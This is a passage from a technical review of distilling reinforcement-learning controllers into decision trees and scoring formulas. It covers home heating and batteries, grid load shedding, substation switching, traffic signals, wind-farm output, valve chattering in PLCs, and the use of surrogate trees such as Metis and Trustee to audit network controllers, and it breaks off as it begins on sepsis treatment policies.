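A differentiable tree can also learn directly from reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning-based Home Energy Management Systems using Differentiable Decision Trees*, Gokhale, Claessens and Develder (2024) trained one in place of the neural network that normally chooses the actions. In a simulated home with a battery, the average daily cost was €3.47 with a tree two tests deep and €3.02 with one three tests deep, compared with €3.34 for the neural network and €4.70 for the usual battery rule. Here too, some training runs produced poor trees.

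Ruddick (2026), in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, used a method called TreeC to train trees directly for the same simulated BOPTEST heat pump. TreeC represents each tree as a list of 61 numbers that specify its tests and actions. In each of 150 rounds, an evolutionary algorithm generates 16 lists, simulates two weeks of heating with each, and uses the better ones to guide the next round. Five training runs required 12,000 simulations, which would take almost 21 days on a single processor thread.

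The next table shows how far each type of controller was from the best result for cost and for discomfort, averaged over six combinations of tariff and season. One degree-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfort range.

| Controller | Extra cost (€ per m²) | Extra discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning combined with MPC | 0.018 | 3.42 |
| TreeC | 0.033 | 0.42 |
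| Model predictive control (MPC) | 0.037 | 2.91 |
| Proportional-integral rule | 0.208 | 6.05 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.266 | 24.41 |

MPC plans ahead using a model of the house and weather forecasts, which were perfect in this test. For the simulated 192-square-metre house, the difference between TreeC and the rule was about €34 over two weeks.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards TreeC, because the figures for MPC and reinforcement learning average many versions, including weak ones, while TreeC's figures come from the best tree of five training runs, with a new tree trained for each tariff and season. But TreeC also beat the neural controller that had the same inputs and actions.

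Reinforcement learning did worse than a simple rule in the same simulated house, so Van Puyvelde and colleagues' trees could be poor heating controllers even if they closely match their DQN teacher. That teacher may have been better than the ones in the table, but we can't tell without a rule-based comparison.

The best TreeC tree simply keeps the house at about 21.2 °C, just above the lower comfort limit of 21 °C for occupied hours, so a technician could get much the same result by setting a thermostat. MPC sometimes let the temperature fall to nearly 20 °C while the house was empty, but this didn't improve the score.

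### Tests outside the simulator

All the results so far come from simulations, some of which used recorded household data. The closest to a field test is a trial that Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) describe in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning…* They built the electrical installations of four houses with real batteries, solar panels and meters. Electric heaters imitated the power use of a household and a charging car. The controllers managed the battery and the car charger but not heating, and the trial had no occupants.

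TreeC produced the trees without a teacher controller to imitate. Over 48 usable days in spring 2024, the costs of simple rules, TreeC and model predictive control (MPC) were within 0.6% of each other. A neural controller that was still learning cost 25.5% more.

Running the third house with its tree cost much more than it would have with an ideal controller. Because the tree was readable, Ruddick and colleagues could find a fault in it: it charged the battery from midnight until three in the afternoon. This may have made sense in the training data, which covered January to March, but in spring it would have been better to wait for solar power. When they replaced this strategy in a simulation with a simple rule to use the home's own solar power, total costs fell by €10.50, enough for TreeC to beat rule-based control across the four houses.

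The faults in the MPC controller were harder to find. After a meter failed to record data, the controller's forecasting program read the previous day's solar output in the wrong order and predicted sunshine at midnight. Ruddick and colleagues say they would have had difficulty noticing such errors without a simulation of the controller. An input to the trees was also 100 times too small for the first few days, but this affected only one charging session.

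Neural controllers have progressed further, to use in real buildings. Ruddick and colleagues cite an earlier one that ran the heating in an office building for three months and cut heating demand by 16.6 to 18.2% compared with a rule-based strategy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a neural controller trained only in a simulator kept an occupied home within its comfort range.

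The same review includes a controller that copied an MPC controller and ran the air conditioning of an office floor and a lecture theatre in Singapore. The copy saved 52% of cooling energy, compared with 58% for the original, and needed a hundredth of the computation. The review doesn't describe this copy as a tree. There seems to be no published test of a distilled tree heating or cooling an occupied building.

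Even a good tree may not be worth installing in an ordinary home. Ruddick simulated a representative set of electrified Belgian homes and found that smarter control lowered bills, especially in poorly insulated houses and those with solar panels or car chargers. On average, though, the savings didn't yet justify the cost and effort of installing the controllers.

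## Tree controllers for power grids, traffic signals and industrial plants

A bad decision by a power grid controller can contribute to a blackout, whereas a bad setpoint from a heating controller leaves a room uncomfortable for an hour or so. A tree used on the grid therefore has to satisfy the people accountable for it in its worst decisions as well as its average ones.

### Disconnecting customers to save the grid

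When a fault such as a short circuit occurs on a transmission line, the voltage nearby drops. It normally recovers once protective switches isolate the fault. If it stays low, more equipment can trip and the failure can spread. Under-voltage load shedding, one of the last defences, disconnects some customers so that the voltage recovers for the rest.

The usual devices follow fixed rules, such as disconnecting a block of customers when the voltage has been too low for a set time. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these rules can't adapt to changing conditions. According to *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, local controllers that don't coordinate can disconnect customers needlessly and still leave the voltage too low elsewhere.

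Dai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a neural load-shedding controller into a decision tree. They intended the tree to help dispatchers, who make the final decisions on grid operation, understand the neural network, and to run in its place on small devices in the field.

Wuhan University's patent application *Deep reinforcement learning emergency control strategy extraction method for power system* (2022) lists several of the same people as the paper and appears to describe the same method. The teacher is a deep Q-network that receives measurements from several recent moments. The test system is the IEEE 39-bus model, a standard simplified version of the New England grid. The researchers recorded the Q-network's decisions during chosen faults and fitted trees to them with different settings.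 They scored each tree on how closely it matched the Q-network, how well it controlled the simulated grid and how complex it was, so that an operator could pick the best compromise.

Dai and colleagues report that their tree controlled the grid better than the neural network, an ordinary tree and an earlier type of oblique tree. But the training data came from particular fault scenarios, and an emergency controller also has to handle faults outside those scenarios.

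### Tests on a weighted sum

In an oblique decision tree, a test can compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. Suppose the right rule is to disconnect customers when

voltage shortfall + 2 × rate of fall > 10,

with the shortfall as a percentage of normal voltage and the rate of fall in percentage points per second. An oblique tree needs one test and two leaves for this.

An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so it has to approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase. If it divides shortfalls between 0 and 10% into five bands, each with its own threshold for the rate of fall, it needs nine tests and ten leaves. It will still make mistakes near the boundary. In the lowest band, from 0 to 2%, the threshold at the boundary's midpoint is a fall of 4.5 points per second. A shortfall of 0.5% with a fall of 4.6 gives a sum of 9.7, so the rule would keep customers connected,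 but the tree disconnects them. With a third input in the sum, five bands for each of two inputs would take 50 leaves.

The shorter tree is harder to read. A dispatcher can check "voltage at this substation below 90%" against a single gauge, but no gauge displays a weighted sum of dozens of voltages, and whether a low voltage at one substation matters depends on all the others. The path-by-path check that An and colleagues used for heating also becomes more complicated, because a path no longer limits each input to its own interval. Leaf counts therefore understate how hard oblique trees are to read. Two leaves below a test with 40 weights may be harder to follow than ten leaves below single-input tests.

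One compromise is to set most of the weights to zero. *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) does this for trees that separate secure from insecure operating conditions. Grid planners can then build the rules into the program that schedules power stations.

### Rerouting power through substations

Grid operators can often relieve an overloaded line without disconnecting customers by changing the connections inside a substation, which reroutes the power. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a PPO network to do this in a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The PPO network picks one of 219 switching actions every five minutes.

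They recorded the network only when at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, which kept quiet periods from dominating the data. The tree has 100 leaves and paths of up to 18 tests. They also fitted a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 much larger trees. They ran everything in 100 scenarios, each lasting up to three weeks of simulated time.

| Controller | Agreement with the network | Scenarios completed | Average survival (days) |
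|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 3 | 5.5 |
| PPO network | – | 37 | 13.5 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 59 | 16.4 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 59 | 16.4 |

Both distilled models lasted longer than the network they were trained to imitate. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network was only partly trained and sampled its actions from its probabilities, while the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. A comparison with a network that always took its most probable action would have been fairer, but they don't include one.

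The forest agreed with the network much less often than the tree did, but survived just as long. Perhaps the task requires few distinct decisions. One branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts the same change at the same substation. A handwritten rule that made this change whenever a line approached its limit might do nearly as well and would be a useful baseline.

The tree saved almost no time in these runs. Dividing the total times by the number of steps gives 3.0 milliseconds per step with the tree, 3.1 with the network and 3.8 with no action, so the simulator must have used most of the time.

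A better reason to use the tree is that its tests are readable. The tests near the top check which busbar (a shared connection point in the substation) a piece of equipment uses, which is also how operators think about switching. But the neural network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, so the tree is a doubtful guide to how the network chose its actions. It might also fail when familiar connections carry unfamiliar loads.

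In one scenario, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit but still completed all three weeks. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend the tree as a candidate for advising operators but say it isn't a safety-certified system. They write that a real deployment would need hard limits on the tree's actions and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions.

### Traffic signals

A traffic signal controller chooses among phases, which are sets of movements that can have a green light together without conflict, such as both directions of the same road. A poor choice therefore delays drivers, but it can't give crossing streams a green light at the same time. *Learning an interpretable traffic signal control policy* still treats signals as safety-critical and argues that a person must be able to understand and regulate the policy. Its polynomial formulas approximated an optimised policy as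 effectively as a deep neural network did.

Zhu, Yin and Chen applied the basic distillation method to traffic signals in *Extracting Decision Tree From Trained Deep Reinforcement Learning in Traffic Signal Control* (2022). They trained a deep Q-network and copied it into decision trees with the CART and ID3 algorithms. These are surrogate trees because they were meant to explain the network's decisions.

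Later work has often replaced the tree with a formula that scores each phase, and the phase with the highest score gets the green light. This suits signals because the same formula works at a junction with four phases or eight, whereas each leaf of a tree is tied to a particular phase.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, distilled five neural controllers into formulas that score each signal phase. A language model proposes candidate formulas, and a review step rejects any that break traffic principles, for example by lowering a phase's score when more cars are waiting. An optimiser then sets a constant bonus or penalty for each phase at each junction to match the neural controller more closely. A new formula replaces the previous one only if it has a better combined score for travel time and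 agreement with the neural controller.

The simulations covered seven road networks, from single junctions in Hangzhou to a 48-junction grid in Manhattan, with five traffic patterns each. The table compares each student with its own teacher over the 35 combinations.

| Teacher | Agreement | Average change in travel time | Cases at least as fast as the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 71% | 11.5% shorter | 17 of 35 |
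| FRAP | 63% | 11.8% shorter | 24 of 35 |
| MPLight | 73% | 0.5% shorter | 21 of 35 |
| TinyLight | 64% | 8.4% longer | 21 of 35 |
| EcoLight, keep or switch | 84% | 18.1% longer | 15 of 35 |
| EcoLight, free choice of phase | 48% | 22.7% shorter | 30 of 35 |

EcoLight normally decides only whether to keep the current phase or move to the next one. The student with the same two options agreed with EcoLight most often but had the worst travel times, which Xie and colleagues attribute to accumulated switching errors. Agreement is easier with two options than with four or eight. The student that could choose any phase matched EcoLight less than half the time but moved traffic much faster.

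They also tried selecting formulas only for agreement, which raised it from 64% to 68% but made journeys 14% longer than the teachers'. Selecting only for travel time lowered agreement to 55% and made journeys 13% shorter. The search measured travel time in the same simulated traffic as the final comparison, so some of the gain may come from tuning to that traffic. But on other traffic patterns in the same road networks, every student except TinyLight's still beat its teacher on average.

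At one Hangzhou junction, the formula distilled from MPLight scores each signal phase by adding its total pressure, its highest pressure in any one direction, a small bonus if it is the current phase and a fixed adjustment for that phase. Pressure is the queue before the junction minus the queue beyond it. The adjustments range from 0.42 to −0.34, so the least favoured phase needs a lead of more than 0.76 on the other terms to outscore the most favoured. Average travel time was 84 seconds with the formula, 86 with MPLight and 104 with MaxPressure, a standard handwritten rule that also compares queues. The formula is close enough to MaxPressure that an engineer might have reached a similar result by adding a few adjustments by hand.

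The formulas distilled from FRAP also need much less memory and computation, averaging 47 bytes of stored numbers instead of 5,476 and 80 arithmetic operations per decision instead of 183,676. Controllers can also be made small enough for a cheap roadside device without distillation. *TinyLight* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a small neural network designed for this purpose, and *SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) searches directly for readable scoring formulas.

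### A wind farm, and the price of a justification

The most detailed industrial case is an offshore wind farm. A wind farm sells its power in advance, based on a forecast. For each quarter-hour, the grid operator charges or pays it for the difference between the power it sold and the power it delivered, at a price that reflects whether the grid had too much or too little power. When the grid has a surplus, the farm can earn money by producing less. But nobody knows the final price until afterwards, and a large farm's own decisions can change it.

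In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to adjust a wind farm's output each minute. They say that companies rarely deploy such networks because a market expert must be able to justify each decision to the farm's operator and the grid operator. A wrong decision can cause serious financial losses.

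They distilled the network into trees and into additive models, which sum curves for single inputs and heatmaps for pairs of inputs. The test simulated the second half of 2023 using real measurements from Norther, a 370-megawatt wind farm off Belgium.

| Controller | Average cost (€ per MW per quarter-hour) |
|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 |
| Price rule | 1.47 |
| Tree, two tests deep | 1.21 |
| Tree, three tests deep | 0.75 |
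| Additive model, edited with expert input | 0.63 |
| The same model, with weighted training | 0.58 |
| Full additive model | 0.36 |
| Neural network | 0.21 |

The price rule, common in industry, amounts to a tree with three leaves. The farm cuts output to the minimum when the estimated price is below −€186 per megawatt-hour, produces as much as possible when it is above €230, and otherwise follows the schedule. Over the six months, the deeper tree would have saved the farm about €4.7 million compared with this rule, but would have cost it about €3.5 million more than the network.

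The comparison puts trees at a disadvantage because a tree three tests deep has at most eight leaves, while the edited additive model has seven curves and heatmaps, each with many levels. A tree with 50 or 100 leaves might have closed part of the gap.

Making the additive model more readable also worsened its performance. In the full model, if the farm had produced more than scheduled earlier in the quarter-hour, it then produced still more. The researchers considered this reasonable when the farm was already adjusting its output on purpose, but not when the forecast had been wrong. They replaced this effect and dropped others that were hard to justify. The edits raised the cost from 0.36 to 0.63, an increase of about €1.8 million over the six months.

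Weighted training recovered some of this. It counts a copying error more heavily if the network earned more than the price rule in that quarter-hour. Unlike VIPER's weight, this one works for continuous outputs. But it emphasises the periods when the network did well, which aren't necessarily the periods when a copying error would cost the most.

Bruninx and colleagues did not run their controller on the real farm. No one seems to have published a trial of a distilled tree running an industrial plant, such as a turbine, furnace or factory line.

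### From tree to valve

Many plants use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeatedly read the sensors, run a program and set the outputs. One of their standard languages, Structured Text, has ordinary if-statements, so an engineer can type in a small tree directly. This invented example sets a steam valve, in per cent, to heat a tank:

```
IF Temperature < 80.0 THEN
    Valve := 60.0;
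ELSE
    Valve := 40.0;
END_IF;
```

The translation is simple, but the program has a fault that a controller with a few fixed actions doesn't. Suppose it is a copy of a network that sets the valve to

50 − 10 × (temperature − 80).

When outputs are numbers, CART normally gives each leaf the average of the teacher's outputs in that leaf. For temperatures spread evenly between 78 and 82 °C, these averages are 60% and 40%. Suppose also that the tank's temperature is steady with the valve at 50% and changes by 0.03 °C per second for each percentage point the valve is above or below 50%.

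| Second | Temperature with tree (°C) | Tree's valve | Temperature with network (°C) | Network's valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8 | 60% | 79.80 | 52.0% |
| 1 | 80.1 | 40% | 79.86 | 51.4% |
| 2 | 79.8 | 60% | 79.90 | 51.0% |
| 3 | 80.1 | 40% | 79.93 | 50.7% |

The network settles towards 50%, but neither leaf of the tree contains that value, so the tree moves the valve by 20 percentage points every second, or 3,600 times an hour. This rapid switching is called chattering, and the repeating swing in temperature is a limit cycle. The temperature still looks acceptable, so a score based on temperature alone would not reflect the wear on the valve.

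More leaves make the jumps smaller. In this example, n evenly spaced leaves give jumps of 40/n percentage points, so one-point jumps require 40 leaves. The valve will still switch back and forth unless one leaf holds the exact output the tank needs.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) looked for this fault on InvertedPendulum-v4, a simulated cart-pole whose controller sets both the strength and direction of each push. Their tree, at most seven tests deep, balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs, as its neural teacher did. But the plotted forces show that the tree rapidly reverses the direction of its pushes, while the network pushes smoothly. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that these reversals could cause severe wear on real hardware.

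The study, a Master's seminar project from July 2026, is better evidence that chattering occurs than of how severe it is. It defines a chattering frequency but doesn't report one. It also puts the pole's limit cycle at about ±0.5 radians, which can't be right because a run fails once the pole passes about 0.21 radians.

Al-Tamari and Kadour kept the tree shallow by adding an input called "pole urgency", the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. A threshold on this input is an oblique test, but it's easier to read than most such tests because an engineer chose the sum in advance and gave it a meaning.

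Continuous outputs can also reduce the tree's return. Ringer and Tokic limited their initial trees to a size of 1,024. On a simulated swimmer with two motors, the tree matched its teacher's score of 355. On two simulated robots with six motors each, the trees scored well below their teachers, with 5,023 compared with 8,898 on one and 1,815 compared with 3,917 on the other. Each leaf has to set all the motor commands at once, which may explain part of the loss, but the harder movements could also contribute.

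To reduce chattering, Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest a low-pass filter, which blends each new output with earlier ones, but this also delays urgent corrections. Another standard remedy, hysteresis, uses separate thresholds for switching up and down. If the tank's valve closes to 40% only above 80.6 °C and opens to 60% only below 79.4 °C, it moves every five seconds instead of every second, but the temperature swings by 1.5 °C instead of 0.3 °C. The program also has to store the valve's last position.

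A more thorough fix is to put a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed number. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) uses reinforcement learning, without a teacher, to train trees with simple linear controllers in their leaves. *ORCAID* combines linear leaves with oblique tests to distill existing controllers. For the tank, a single leaf with the network's own formula would remove the chattering. In a larger tree, the output can still jump where two leaves meet, unless their formulas give the same value at the boundary.

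## Keeping the neural network and using a tree to inspect it

When a surrogate tree is used only to explain a controller, the neural network still makes the decisions and keeps its performance. Engineers read the tree to learn which inputs drive the network and where the network goes wrong. Because the tree doesn't control the system, its mistakes can't cause wear on a valve, reduce a robot's return or push the system into unfamiliar states.

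Meng and colleagues, who built Metis, argue that network operators need such a tool because they can't find the fault when a neural network performs badly, or predict what a manual change to it would do. Many methods developed for image recognition examine which artificial neurons respond to an input, but operators would rather know which measurements lead to which action. A tree shows this in the same form as the handwritten rules they already use.

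The tree needs a fixed list of inputs, but a routing optimiser takes in a map of the network and paths of varying length. For this optimiser, Metis instead scores how much each link matters to each path.

### The last bitrate at the top of the tree

Metis's tree for Pensieve, the neural network that picks video bitrates, has 200 leaves and 199 tests. Meng and colleagues printed the top four layers, which hold at most 15 of those tests, and coloured each node to show the bitrates chosen for the states that pass through it. The first two layers sort the states into four groups by the last bitrate. Tests of the buffer, the download speed and the last download time appear further down.

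Meng and colleagues treated the prominence of the last bitrate as a discovery because most handwritten rules start from the buffer or a speed forecast. But that prominence clearly comes from the quality of experience (QoE) score, which subtracts points for every change of bitrate.

They then redesigned the network to connect the last bitrate directly to the output layer. Both designs can represent the same policies, but the new one is easier to train. It scored 5.1% higher on average on the test recordings and needed 550,000 fewer training epochs to match the original's score, which saved 23 hours. Pensieve's reported gap to the best possible score, calculated with the whole recording known in advance, is 9.6 to 14.3%, so the redesign closed roughly a third to a half of that gap.

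This is the best result for people who want to keep the network, because the improved controller is still a network. But a tree wasn't needed to find the same clue. A year earlier, in *Cracking Open the Black Box*, Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019) had examined Pensieve with LIME, which fits a linear formula to a model's behaviour around a single decision. Over 6,816 decisions, the last bitrate carried 37.7% of the total weight, the buffer 18.4% and the latest download speed 15.4%, while no other input reached 3%.

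Dethise and colleagues checked this on the network itself by replacing every input except the top three with its average value. QoE hardly changed. ComTree's most readable tree, published six years later, uses the same three inputs.

Meng and colleagues also don't report a version in which a different input, such as the buffer, feeds directly into the output layer. Some of the 5.1% may therefore come from the shorter connection itself, regardless of which input uses it.

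### Two bitrates that Pensieve rarely chose

Dethise and colleagues had also counted how often Pensieve picked each bitrate. It chose 750 kbps 47% of the time and the top bitrate 3% of the time, but almost never 1,200 or 2,850 kbps. A slow network would not explain why it rarely used these two middle bitrates, although it could explain why it avoided the highest one.

Meng and colleagues found that the neural network, Pensieve, and its tree both rarely chose a middle bitrate. To investigate, they played a 1,000-second video over links with fixed speeds between 300 and 4,500 kbps. A 3,000 kbps link delivers about 2,850 kbps of video, so the best policy is to choose 2,850 kbps every time. Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps, and the tree reproduced this switching.

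They then read the network's output probabilities. On this link the network gave very little probability to 2,850 kbps and switched between the bitrates on either side. Meng and colleagues think training caused the gap. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that earn a good reward, and once four of the six bitrates earned one, the network may have stopped choosing the other two. They also suggest that Pensieve's training did not include similar conditions. That seems less likely, because Dethise and colleagues found many training recordings in which the missing bitrates would have been appropriate.

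It's not clear how much the missing bitrates hurt Pensieve's performance. Dethise and colleagues compared Pensieve on fixed-speed links with an ideal controller that could choose any bitrate. Pensieve never scored more than 0.15 points per chunk below the ideal controller, and it lost no more near the missing bitrates than elsewhere.

A rough calculation shows how that is possible. A player can average 2,850 kbps by choosing 4,300 for 41% of its chunks and 1,850 for the rest. Its average quality is the same as at a constant 2,850, so it loses points only when it changes bitrate, 2.45 each time. A loss of 0.15 points per chunk corresponds to one change every 16 chunks, or about one a minute.

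Meng and colleagues call the switching suboptimal, but their results on a 1,300 kbps link are mixed. A buffer-based rule scored 1.050, Pensieve 0.983 and the tree 0.986. Two other handwritten rules, which also settle on a single bitrate, did worse than Pensieve, and one of them, RobustMPC, scored only 0.803. Meng and colleagues attribute RobustMPC's poor score on the faster link to settling before it had built up enough buffer. Skipping a bitrate therefore lowered Pensieve's score by about 6% relative to the best rule, which is less than some rules lost through other faults.

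### Repairing the policy through the tree

Counting, fixed-speed links and output probabilities were enough to find and study the gap without a tree, but the tree was useful for repairing it.

Distillation produces a list of states and bitrates that an engineer can edit. Meng and colleagues sampled the pairs with missing bitrates more often, until each of these bitrates made up about 1% of the data, and fitted a new tree. Its QoE was about 1% higher than the network's on average, and 4% higher at the 75th percentile on Norwegian 3G. Reinforcement learning doesn't produce a table of correct bitrates to edit, so to fix the network itself, the engineer would have to penalise the imbalance in the reward and retrain for hours or days, without knowing whether the missing bitrates would come back.

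The method worked only because Pensieve occasionally chose the missing bitrates, which provided pairs to sample. Meng and colleagues don't report whether the new tree settled on 2,850 kbps on the 3,000 kbps link, so it isn't certain that the gain came from using the missing bitrates more often.

The repair also changed only the tree. An operator who wants the extra 1% has to run the tree in place of the network, so this result supports deploying trees more than using them as surrogates.

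### How Trustee extracts a tree

Metis was designed for networking systems trained by reinforcement learning. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, present Trustee, which can fit a tree to any model that returns an answer for a given input. They wanted to find models that do well on test data for reasons that won't hold in operation. Trustee works like this, with the settings they suggest:

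1. Record the model's answers on its training data.
2. Draw a random 30% of these cases, fit a tree to one part of the sample and test it on the rest.
3. Add another copy of each case the tree got wrong to the data, and repeat from the second step, 50 times in all.
4. Keep the tree that matches the model best, and cut it down to the ten branches that handle the most cases.
5. Do all of this ten times and choose the tree that agrees most with the other nine.

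The fourth step lets a reader decide how many branches to read. In one example, it cut a tree of 899 nodes to three branches. The fifth step reduces the influence of chance on the tree. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped this step and made 50 trees for the same model, most agreed closely, but a few matched the others only about 80% of the time.

The third step resembles DAgger, except that the tree never runs and the extra cases are copies of old ones. This does little harm for a classifier, but for a controller, the tree describes the policy only in the states someone has already recorded.

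### Shortcuts in traffic classifiers

Jacobs and colleagues describe four models in detail. They scored the first three by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Model's task | What the tree tested | What happened when the researchers changed the data |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs) | Three bytes near the start of each recording | F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.40 after changes to the first 128 bytes |
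| Detect Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory | The largest packet the server sent back | The model missed all 1,000 new attacks |
| Detect several kinds of malicious traffic | A counter that depends on the sender's operating system and distance | F1 fell from 0.999 to an average of 0.28 on a university's traffic |
| Detect devices infected by Mirai, a malicious program | The number of packets sent recently | Anomaly scores fell to normal levels when attack packets arrived more slowly |

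The VPN model received 784 bytes of each recording, yet a tree with three tests matched all its decisions on the test data. The researchers traced this to how the recordings were stored. Most VPN recordings lacked a header that the others had, so the same byte position held different information in each group, and the model could tell the groups apart without learning anything about VPNs.

Trustee's developers list seven cases. Pensieve is the only controller, and the others classify traffic or devices or detect anomalies. For Pensieve, they report a match of 0.99 between tree and network and a potential weakness on unfamiliar data, but leave the details to a separate technical report. Metis's 200-leaf tree matched Pensieve on 84.3% of choices. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Trustee normally measures the match for this kind of model by F1 and the developers' summary doesn't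 give the size of Trustee's tree.

In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (January 2025), Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues extended the count to nine models from eight papers. They judged none of the models credible and traced every problem to the training data. They developed Trustee themselves, the article is an editorial that was not peer reviewed, and they chose the eight papers through an informal search. They acknowledge that their work has mainly covered supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

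They also say that all nine models had F1 scores close to 1. It's unclear what this means for Pensieve, which has no correct labels to compare its choices with. The finding is a strong warning about traffic classifiers, but we can't tell from one controller how common such faults are in others.

### When the tree misses the fault

A surrogate tree can misrepresent the network in the states where the network fails. Agreement is averaged over recorded states, so it can be high even if the tree misses rare failures. If a network fails in 0.5% of states, a tree could match it in the other 99.5% and describe none of the failures. Keeping only the most frequently used branches makes this more likely.

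A tree that agrees perfectly with a model can still show only a small part of what the model can use. Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes that the VPN tree tested so that VPN traffic looked like other traffic. According to the tree, the model should then have misclassified every VPN sample, but its accuracy didn't change. The tree had correctly identified one shortcut, but the model could also use others among the remaining bytes. Its performance fell to chance only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes.

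The Heartbleed tree was incomplete in a similar way. The new attacks contained packets about as large as the old ones, so the tree's first test should still have caught them. But the model missed them all, probably because it also relied on timing, which the researchers had changed by closing each connection sooner. They had noticed the timing pattern only after removing packet size from the data and looking for the next most important input.

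Among controllers, the power-grid tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled likewise relied on different inputs from its neural teacher.

To support their use of trees, Meng and colleagues compared them with LIME and LEMNA, a related method designed for data that arrives in sequence. They grouped the recorded states into as many as 50 clusters, fitted each method's formulas within each cluster, and repeated this 100 times. LIME and LEMNA predicted the wrong action 1.2 to 1.7 times as often as the trees. The Pensieve tree was wrong for 15.7% of choices, which implies error rates of roughly 19 to 27% for LIME and LEMNA. The root-mean-square errors of LIME and LEMNA, which give more weight to large mistakes, were 1.2 to 3.2 times those of the trees.

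So trees are better copies of a whole policy than these sets of formulas. But LIME was designed to explain one decision at a time, and the comparison doesn't test how well it does that. The comparison also doesn't show whether the tree's remaining errors fall in the states where the network fails.

Meng and colleagues accept that an interpretation can be wrong, but argue that trees are concise and clear enough for an operator to spot the rare mistake easily. The VPN example makes this hard to accept, because that tree had only three tests and nothing in it would have shown a reader that the model could do without those bytes. Neither Meng's group nor Jacobs's studied whether operators notice such errors, and Jacobs and colleagues say that user studies are still needed.

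Trustee's procedure suggests a better reply, which is to use the tree to form hypotheses and test each one on the network. A fault that appears when the network is tested is real, even if the tree that led to it is poor. Jacobs and colleagues add that finding no fault in the tree is no reason to trust the network.

### Searching for failures directly

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, a more recent audit, looks for failures without a surrogate tree. Its threshold rules guard the neural sender Sage, and it also covers Pensieve and a neural network called Park, which assigns requests to servers in a distributed data store. Its search for bad conditions can reach states outside ordinary recordings, which a tree fitted to those recordings is most likely to miss.

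An engineer could combine the two methods by recording the network under the bad conditions and fitting a surrogate tree to the recorded states. No audit published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, or to have used a surrogate tree to find a new fault in a controller and then confirmed it on the network. The only controller in the 2025 editorial is Pensieve, from 2017.

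## Tree policies for sepsis and intensive care

Researchers who train treatment policies for intensive care usually have only the records of past patients, whereas an engineer who suspects a fault in a video controller can change its inputs and run it again. Doctors also need to question a dose recommended by a tree before giving it.

Much of this work concerns sepsis, a severe infection in which the organs begin to fail. Clinicians treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Space* (2022) that the 2021 international guidelines set a target blood pressure but do not specify how much fluid to give or how to choose and adjust the vasopressor.

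### Turning hospital records into a control problem

Most studies use MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and some add eICU, which pools records from many American hospitals. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, selected 17,898 patients from the third version, MIMIC-III, of whom 2,315 died. They divided each patient's stay, from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 48 hours after it, into four-hour windows.

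The state for each window is a list of 48 numbers, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. If a window contains several readings of the same kind, the researchers average or sum them.

Each action combines a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose. Each dose has five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. Level 0 means no dose, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave. A leaf with level 4 therefore doesn't specify an exact dose, because all doses in the top quartile count as the same level.

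Survival earns 15 points at the end of the stay, and death costs 15. Until then, the reward for each window is mainly

−0.125 × change in SOFA − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

SOFA is a score for organ failure that runs from 0 to 24. Lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen, and the tanh function limits its effect on the reward to between −2 and 2. If SOFA rises by two and lactate by one, the reward is −0.25 − 1.52 = −1.77. A one-unit rise in lactate therefore counts for as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. A clinician might well dispute this weighting, but it would not appear in a tree fitted to the finished policy.

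Wang and colleagues used two-hour windows from a newer version of MIMIC, and their policy sets exact doses of fluid and of three classes of vasopressor. A tree would need many leaves to match such precise doses.

### The 2017 network and the AI Clinician

Early studies tried to forecast what a patient would need. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Celi and colleagues used first-day measurements from 3,014 patients to predict their fluid needs on the second day, with 77.8% accuracy. Reinforcement learning instead searches for the sequence of doses that leads to the best outcome.

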